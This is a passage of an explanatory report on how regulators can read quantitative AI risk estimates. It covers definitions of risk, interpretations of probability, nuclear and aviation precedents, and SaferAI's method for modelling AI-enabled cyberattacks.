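# Quantitative AI risk estimates for regulators: what policymakers can and cannot take from them

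## What does a probability of harm from AI mean?

A risk estimate states how likely a defined harm is within a defined period, or how much harm to expect. Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear reactors and aircraft for decades, and banks and insurers depend on them, but estimates for artificial intelligence are recent. Research institutes publish the yearly odds that someone starts an epidemic with an AI system's help, and forecasters estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers to model "systemic" risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Regulators have to decide whether such estimates justify action, which is difficult partly because people use "probability" for several different quantities.

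### Risk as a list of answers

Much quantitative work on risk starts from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which splits "what is the risk?" into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Because no list of scenarios is ever complete, Kaplan and Garrick added a final entry, with its own probability, for everything nobody has thought of. For a technology as new as AI, that entry may account for much of the risk.

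They also distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowing boat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Public measurements of AI are mostly of hazard. Touzet and colleagues argue that an AI model's score on a test of hacking or virology should be treated as an input to a risk model, because the score isn't in units of harm and doesn't include a likelihood.

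The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that prohibits some uses of AI and attaches duties to others, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change this definition. The definition is standard in product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international safety standards, also uses it, and the EU's 2023 product safety regulation has a nearly identical one (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry).

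The Act's definition covers the second and third of the three questions. It leaves the first, what can happen, to other articles, which refer to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It specifies no period or population, and the word "combination" is imprecise. A regulator could multiply probability by severity, or could look at severity first and consider probability only in the severe cases. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that starting from severity puts different systems into the high-risk class than starting from probability does. They also note that the Commission has so far presented no method for the calculation.

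### Probability of what?

In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) illustrated the three questions with a fire or explosion that had a likelihood of 0.01% and would cause $100,000 in damage and two injuries. The example leaves out the period the likelihood covers. A 0.01% chance per year means one such fire every 10,000 years on average, while a 0.01% chance per day means a chance of about 3.6% over a year. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) includes the period in the simplest definition, the probability that a system fails in a given time frame.

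Weather forecasts are ambiguous in the same way, as Gasiola and colleagues explain. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It can also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is close to certain, or that it will rain over about 40% of the area.

For AI the gap between readings can be enormous. Take a service in which every interaction has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing some serious harm, say a fatal piece of medical advice, and suppose that people have a billion interactions with it a day. In a year that makes 365 billion interactions, and an expected 0.365 harms. The chance of at least one is one minus the chance that all 365 billion pass safely:

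1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.365) ≈ 0.31

So a harm that almost never happens has a 31% chance of happening this year. All of the following figures describe the same service.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| This interaction causes the harm | 1 in a trillion |
| A given user, with ten interactions a day, suffers it this year | about 1 in 270 million |
| Someone suffers it today | 0.1% |
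| Someone suffers it this year | 31% |
| Someone suffers it within ten years | 97% |

The calculation assumes that harm in one interaction is independent of harm in any other, but software often fails in many conversations at once, as when a bad update affects thousands of them. If the harms came only in batches of a hundred, with the same expected number of victims, the yearly chance of having any would drop from 31% to about 0.4%, but a year with any victims would have at least a hundred.

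Gasiola and colleagues show why the choice of event matters legally: the same system can look low-risk or high-risk depending on which event the probability describes. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year accumulates across users and over time. Their example is social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects add up. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider whose system falls in a listed critical area may itself judge that the system poses no significant risk and so take it out of the high-risk class. They argue that such a provider will be tempted to choose the event that suits it, which they call "risk hacking". Their argument rests on incentives, and they document no provider doing this. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations,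 which would take little extra work in the example above, where one multiplication leads from each row of the table to the next. The regulator would still have to make the policy choice of which row should count.

A probability of harm also depends on whose actions and which conditions it covers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a present yearly probability of 0.15% for an epidemic started on purpose by an individual or very small group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 0.3% for 2028 for any human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Because these estimates cover different events, the twofold difference between them does not show that the sources disagree.

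### Counts, confidence and ignorance

Nobody could have measured the one-in-a-trillion probability in the example. To support it with 95% confidence by observation alone, a company would have to observe about three trillion interactions without harm, which would take about eight years at a billion a day. Most figures for the gravest AI harms could not have been measured either.

An observed frequency is the number of harms in a given number of trials. A subjective probability expresses a person's degree of confidence as a number. Kaplan and Garrick blamed most of the long dispute between the two schools on both using the word "probability", and they used a lottery to relate confidence to frequency. In their example, a person draws a coupon blindfolded from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They call the person's degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or lower "probability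 0.632". The person can then use the same scale for a horse race, or for an event that will happen once or never.

The estimated probability of harm depends on which interpretation of probability a regulator adopts. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and sees no harm. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a strict frequentist may then put the probability at zero, which rewards a provider for collecting little data. A Bayesian, who updates a prior judgement on the evidence, will put it somewhat above zero. A cautious regulator could use the upper 95% confidence bound, which is about three in a million. At a billion interactions a day, that rate would allow up to 3,000 harms daily, so the test is very weak evidence about a service that large.

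The standing objection to subjective probabilities is that they are only opinions. The statistician David Spiegelhalter calls probability "a construction based on personal or collective judgements and (often doubtful) assumptions". *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) replies that the same could apply to almost any area of mathematics. Kaplan and Garrick went further, holding that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. In practice, forecasters disagree widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of two hundred. But the range narrowed markedly once respondents had seen the result of a relevant trial and one another's forecasts, so some of the spread came from differences in what people knew.

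Researchers can check such probabilities by comparing many forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about as often as predicted, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Superforecasters are generalists who have been highly accurate on short-term questions. But even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, an event they give a 0.3% chance per year would take about three centuries to occur, on average.

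Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to separate two sources of uncertainty. A player has seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which face will come up is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance, while uncertainty about what is on the hidden faces is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. The probability of a star is one third, going by the faces the player has seen. The player can be one-sixth confident of a star if only the one already seen is counted, and a star is four-sixths plausible if the three hidden faces are counted too. Treating each hidden face as a coin toss between star and blank gives a probability of five twelfths. No study will reveal the next roll, but the player could learn what is on the hidden faces by turning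 the die over, and a regulator can likewise reduce epistemic uncertainty by ordering tests or collecting incident reports.

Lohn thinks that ignorance is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI risk, and that a single probability hides this. Lohn thinks officials should also ask how strong the evidence for harm is and how strong the evidence against it is. Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view, that where data are short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". The two positions are closer than they sound, because for the die Kaplan and Garrick would have spread probability over the possible long-run frequencies of a star, from one sixth to four sixths, instead of giving one number. Lohn objects that such a spread needs weights, and that the evidence seldom justifies any particular ones.

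### One number or a range

A point estimate is a single figure. An interval is a range that the estimator believes, with a stated confidence, contains the true value, and a distribution gives a weight to every possible value. Suppose the chance of harm per interaction in the earlier example could be one in ten trillion, one in a trillion or one in a hundred billion, and the three seem equally likely. The yearly chance of harm is then 3.6%, 31% or 97%, with an average of 44%. A regulator who received only the middle figure would not know that the chance could be as high as 97%.

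Righetti gives ranges throughout. If AI systems came to teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of a lone-attacker epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% interval for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. The detailed table gives that figure as 1.05%, but the extra digit is meaningless with an interval that wide. Relying on it would be false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. One person's interval also differs from the spread between people's estimates, since the members of a panel can agree closely on a median while each thinks the true value could lie almost anywhere.

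Expected harm reduces the whole distribution of outcomes to an average. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the common formula, probability times consequence, in units such as euros per year. In Righetti's model, the rise in the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at some $8 million a death. An official can use this figure to weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. But at 1.0%, about ninety-nine years in a hundred would pass without any such epidemic, and the remaining one could kill millions. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the formula because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and insisted on probability "and" consequence. Gasiola and colleagues raise the same objection in law. The EU AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in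 public places without asking how probable the harm is, which multiplying probability by consequence cannot explain.

### With the AI system and without it

Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question, and uplift is the increase in risk from using AI. In Righetti's estimate, the uplift is 0.85 percentage points, or nearly a sevenfold rise. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The 90% interval around the baseline reaches 1.4%, which is above the central estimate for the world with AI. That alone does not show that the uplift could be zero, because both figures depend on some of the same uncertain quantities, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. Errors in those shared quantities can make both figures far too high or far too low while affecting the ratio between them less.

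"Uplift" can also refer more narrowly to an increase in skill. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of laboratory tasks with 153 novices and found no significant uplift: 5.2% of those with access to AI language models completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift raised the forecasters' median probability of a large outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Skill is one of several requirements for causing harm, so a fivefold increase in skill does not imply a fivefold increase in risk.

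That last number is a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely an outcome is if a stated event happens or a measure is taken. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports several from 46 experts. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The figure was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, falling to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

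The last pair is the most useful to a regulator because the difference between its figures is an estimate of what a policy would achieve. The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes the effects of whatever AI the experts expected by then. A conditional forecast is also not necessarily causal, because a world in which AI passes the virology test early is probably also one in which AI is better at much else. And a condition can be met earlier than forecast. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so by April 2025.

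### Three kinds of figure

Some of the estimates regulators receive come from risk models. The modeller breaks an accident or attack into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. A Monte Carlo simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a range of possible results. Righetti's 1.0% comes from a model of this kind. Where data are lacking, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, so a model's output can depend largely on opinion. The advantage of a risk model is that critics can find the step they dispute and change it.

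Forecasts based on judgement have no such steps. A person considers everything together and gives a number, as the institute's experts did and as others do for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. A regulator can ask for the forecaster's reasons and look at their record.

A limit set by rule is a decision about how much harm to accept, so evidence cannot prove it true or false. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm above which a regulator or developer must act. A capability threshold is a limit on what an AI system can do, and is used as a proxy for a risk threshold. Righetti uses both. One trigger is a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza, and Righetti compares the resulting damage with $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework defines harm as severe.

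Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model their risks and regulators compare the resulting estimates with limits fixed in advance. The estimates and limits must cover the same event, period and population. For example, regulators can't compare a limit of one death a year with an estimated one-in-a-trillion chance of death per interaction without knowing the number of interactions per year.

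## How do nuclear and aviation regulators use risk figures?

Nuclear and aviation regulators have compared risk estimates with fixed limits for decades. In both industries, engineering rules came first, and regulators added probabilities later for questions they could not answer with the rules.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until 1975, at first required designers to show that a plant could survive a list of "credible" accidents. It relied on the containment building to hold in any radioactivity. In 1966 experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach that building, so officials had to argue that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, without a good estimate of its probability. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that one mid-1960s estimate, based on very little data, was as high as one major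 accident in 500 years of operation. Another put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff judged these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. The AEC's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Sixty people worked on it, and it cost about $4 million.

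Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Fault trees are useful because engineers seldom have data on the failure of a whole system but do have data on parts such as pumps and valves.

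Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of two pumps can supply emergency water, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. Now add a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. The emergency cooling then fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst could easily overlook this "common-cause" failure, which makes the accident eleven times as likely.

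Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Wellock writes that Rasmussen had expected to confirm the traditional figure of one in a million. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980, the chance of a meltdown would be one in 200 each year. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little came from the giant pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on in safety reviews.

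The executive summary was more reassuring. It compared the risk from reactors with the risks from hurricanes, air crashes and meteorites, and put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way.

### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the stated uncertainty far too small. The study's team had lacked data, handled common-cause failures inadequately and in places used wrong statistical methods. Other errors overstated the risk, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise,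 which had helped save the Browns Ferry plant during a fire in 1975. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They also found that the executive summary described the study poorly, and that the study was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it.

One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which is only enough to establish, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only the model supported the difference.

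In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the study's executive summary and calling the overall risk figure unreliable. The agency told staff they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Lewis had asked for much the same, and in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* he urged the agency to use the method to direct research and regulation towards the weak points of reactors.

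Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had not predicted this sequence, and had studied a reactor from another manufacturer. But they had identified small leaks and operator error as leading causes of a meltdown, and had expected the containment to hold in most cases, as it did here. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the episode, credits the accident with rescuing the method, because the official inquiries called for more use of it. The accident supported the team's ranking of dangers but could not show whether their figure of one in 20,000 was right.

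### From safety goals to rules

The inquiries also pressed the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC document, traces the answer to a 1980 proposal by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. For each kind of risk, the committee suggested a limit above which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower goal. Its goal for large-scale fuel melting was one in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee thought the possibility of earthquakes and sabotage would make it hard to demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence. It also proposed spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early one, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once.

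The NRC adopted simpler goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The first goal applies to an average person living within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak 2008, *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*). By the 1975 study's figures, an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident was one in 1,600, and 0.1% of that is one in 1.6 million. Engineers can calculate damage to a reactor more reliably than deaths among its neighbours, so the NRC also uses two substitute measures. One is a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, and the other is a frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

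The safety goals do not bind plant owners directly. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, reminded the commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation, but influenced various regulatory actions", mainly the analysis the agency does before it orders changes to existing plants.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, comes closer to a numerical rule. It applies when an owner asks to change a plant's licence, for instance to keep a backup generator out of service longer during repairs. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the two frequencies per reactor-year.

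| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request, normally without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
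| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

If a plant has a core damage frequency of three in 100,000, a change that adds two in a million is eligible for approval. A change that adds two in 100,000 normally is not, although the new total of five in 100,000 would be only half the one-in-10,000 benchmark. The guide thus gives most weight to the change in risk, which is less sensitive than the total to errors shared by the before and after calculations. It also tells staff not to treat the boundaries as sharp lines, because the calculations are uncertain.

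Passing this test is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is openly seeking an exemption. It must preserve "defence in depth", meaning several independent barriers against the same accident. It must keep adequate safety margins, such as a pipe that can withstand more pressure than it should ever meet. The owner must also monitor the results. These conditions exist because a calculation covers only the failures that somebody thought to include, while a thick containment wall also protects against others. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed". Since a 1995 policy statement, it has encouraged probabilistic methods wherever the data support them, as a complement to the engineering rules.

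### Britain's upper and lower limits

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed its risk limits for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and later extended them to industry in general. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. It treats a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

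Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, or 0.3 expected deaths over 30 years. A new valve that halves the risk would prevent 0.15 deaths. In 2001 the HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes the valve's benefit worth about £150,000. The company should probably install the valve if it costs £200,000, because the law is deliberately weighted towards safety, but it can refuse if the valve costs £10 million.

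The HSE also suggests that the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people should stay below one in 5,000 a year. Limits on individual risk can miss this danger, because an accident may threaten a whole town even when each resident's risk is small. The HSE describes all these figures as guidelines that call for judgement, and leaves it to the company to show that it has done enough.

### One in a billion flight hours

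For large passenger aircraft, European and US regulators require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable". They interpret this in their guidance as an average of no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. Regulators derived the limit from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth due to aircraft systems. For new designs to do no worse, systems could cause no more than one catastrophe per 10 million hours. Assuming about 100 ways for systems to cause one, regulators divided that total equally, which allowed each way one per billion hours.

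No manufacturer could demonstrate a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by flying. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate that many hours. The manufacturer instead lists the aircraft's functions, works out what would happen if each failed, and sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. It then uses fault trees to calculate the probability of these failures from component failure rates known from tests and service. It also looks for single events that could cause several failures at once, such as an engine explosion that cuts several hydraulic lines. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

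Aviation regulators do not accept a failure probability for software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever particular conditions occur. Developers must therefore follow a process of specification, review and testing that is stricter when a failure could do more harm.

Using risk figures this way depends on honest assumptions and on a regulator that acts on the results. Boeing's safety analysis of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a faulty activation, and the function relied on one sensor at a time. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to an analysis that a congressional committee released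 in 2019. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

### The Space Shuttle's two probabilities

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a disaster was on any given flight. Working engineers said about one in 100. Managers said one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

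No track record supported the managers' figure. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 launches, and Feynman thought that exceptional care might reduce the rate to one in 100. Officials argued that a vehicle carrying people had to be extremely reliable, but that requirement was no evidence of how reliable the shuttle actually was. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Managers were reassured because those flights returned safely, but the failure of one of these seals later destroyed *Challenger*.

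NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 missions. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. Even the engineers may have underestimated the risk of the early flights, which NASA's analysts later put at about one in nine.

Reactor manufacturers had made a similar mistake. Around 1970, regulators asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds of the resulting accident at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. An AEC adviser called the company's numbers "fake probabilities". Figures as low as General Electric's usually come from multiplying small probabilities as if no single cause could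 make several parts fail together. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice within a week at the Salem plant in New Jersey, whose reactor came from another manufacturer, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand.

### How well have the predictions held up?

American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown at a large commercial plant. If the 1975 estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of at least one in that time would be 22%. The record is therefore compatible with the estimate, but it is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about one in 200,000 and one in 900.

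The worldwide record looks worse, with three severe accidents at large commercial reactors in some 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores melted. At the rate estimated in the 1975 study, we would expect one accident, with only an 8% chance of three or more. Counting each reactor separately gives five meltdowns, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is just at the edge of the study's factor-of-five range. But Rasmussen's team analysed only two American plants. Chernobyl had a very different design, and a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, whereas the 1975 study had counted floods and earthquakes as minor contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had already questioned that conclusion for earthquakes.

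Opinions on the estimate differed from the beginning. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the 1975 results could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and probably overstated it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that plant risk studies assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Four decades later, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, judged the frequencies "more or less right" except where data had been missing (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

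Aviation risk figures are easier to check because there are far more events. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. At a little over two hours a flight, that is about one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours from all causes, including pilot error and weather. This is slightly below the rate of one per 10 million that regulators allowed for system failures alone. The record would be worse if the industry's calculations were generally badly wrong, but it does not confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for any particular failure.

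### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Nuclear and aviation risk figures became usable because engineers knew the components, had data on their failures and worked with designs that changed slowly. Outsiders could also check the calculations, and regulators could make companies act on the results. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Engineers can draw a reactor as a set of pumps, valves and pipes, each with a known purpose. AI developers train a model instead of assembling it from such parts, and, as Touzet and colleagues put it, they have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. An analyst can still break down what surrounds the model,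 such as filters, access controls and human approvals, or the steps that a criminal would have to complete. In the resulting fault tree, the model itself would be a single large component with an uncertain failure rate. Aviation's treatment of software suggests controlling that component through the development process instead of assigning it a probability.

An AI company with a billion interactions a day can measure how often its system gives a certain kind of wrong answer, much as an airline can count faulty sensors. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but there was none for nuclear meltdowns in 1975 either. The greater difficulty is estimating how likely the intermediate steps towards a catastrophe are. Pump failures in one nuclear plant are good evidence about similar pumps in another, while failures in a laboratory test of an AI model may be poor evidence about its behaviour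 elsewhere. Misuse adds a further difficulty because attackers adapt and look for a system's weakest point. The nuclear advisory committee named sabotage as one reason why very low accident frequencies were so hard to demonstrate.

Reactors run for decades with few major changes, whereas developers replace AI models within months, and users connect the same model to new tools. In the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team declined to multiply their estimate by the 1,000 reactors the United States might have by 2000, because the later plants would differ from those they had studied. Regulators should be at least as cautious when they apply an estimate for last year's AI model to this year's.

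Whether risk estimates get independent review depends more on policy than on technology. The 1975 study improved understanding only after outsiders had criticized it in detail. Its successor, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC substantially revised it after public criticism of the 1987 draft, then put the second version through two more reviews. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often lack access to AI models. Jackson and colleagues say it is still an open question who should build and check AI risk models, and point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term.

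AI regulators have some power to demand changes. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But unlike the builder of a reactor or an airliner, the provider needs no licence before release, so the regulator generally has to make the case for intervention after the model is on the market.

Advocates of quantification correctly reply that nuclear estimates also began with poor data. The AEC's own advisers doubted the project, and one asked in 1972, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Regulators still learned more from the flawed 1975 study than they would have by waiting for good data, because it revealed which accidents mattered and criticism of it led the NRC to commission research on human error, fires and earthquakes. By 1990, NUREG-1150 could draw on 15 more years of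 data, and Bartel reports that its results were similar to those of 1975 but showed the plants to be somewhat safer.

Early attempts to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents also failed for two decades. General Electric began trying to calculate accident probabilities for military reactors in 1953 and still had no working model in 1964, because it lacked data and could not identify all the paths to an accident. Later progress came from thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar equipment. AI developers can run tests much faster than a utility can accumulate reactor-years, but the results go out of date with each new model unless they measure something that carries over to the next one, such as how often human reviewers miss a harmful request.

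For now, AI regulators could adopt the NRC's January 1979 instructions. Officials would use early risk estimates to compare safeguards and decide where to inspect first, but would not license or ban a system based mainly on the total risk estimate.

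## How is a quantitative model of AI risk built?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to do for AI roughly what Rasmussen's team did for reactors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method. The modeller chooses scenarios, splits each one into factors, and estimates the risk without AI. The modeller then picks indicators of what an AI system can do, asks experts how those abilities would change the factors, and combines the answers by simulation. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses the method to build nine models of cyberattacks.

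Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year, locking a victim's files and demanding payment to unlock them. If 2% of these 1,000 attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the baseline risk is 20 successful attacks and $20 million in damage a year.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

Because nobody can model every possible cyberattack, SaferAI's team sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations in their example. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that were already common. Four cybersecurity experts helped them narrow the list to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

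They then split each scenario into the four factors from the invented example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. AI could increase the number of attackers by making attacks easy enough for newcomers, or the attempts per attacker by letting existing groups work faster. A single figure for "number of attacks" would not show which of the two had changed.

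Analysts usually need to split the probability of success further. SaferAI's modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, and include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. In the invented example, a group might have a 20% chance of getting into the victim's network, then a 25% chance of gaining control of the important machines, and then a 40% chance of locking the files and disabling the backups. Multiplying the three gives a 2% chance of success, by the same arithmetic as in a reactor's fault tree. Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If there are two ways into the network, each with a 10% chance of working, a group that can try both independently has a 19% chance of getting in, and a group that can try only one has a 10% chance.

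Modellers have to judge how finely to split an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a test of AI ability. But each split commits the modeller to particular routes and leaves out others that an expert might have considered when answering a broader question. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, in which case multiplying their answers together describes an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where data already exist for a whole step.

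### Estimating the baseline

The team's published example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack small firms through flaws in their public web applications. No agency counts such groups, so the modellers started with a larger population and narrowed it down. They assumed there were 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with software from larger ransomware operators. They judged that about 200 of these were groups of about ten people. Of those, 40% might target small firms, 40% of the remainder might both steal and lock data, and 29% of the remainder after that might get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

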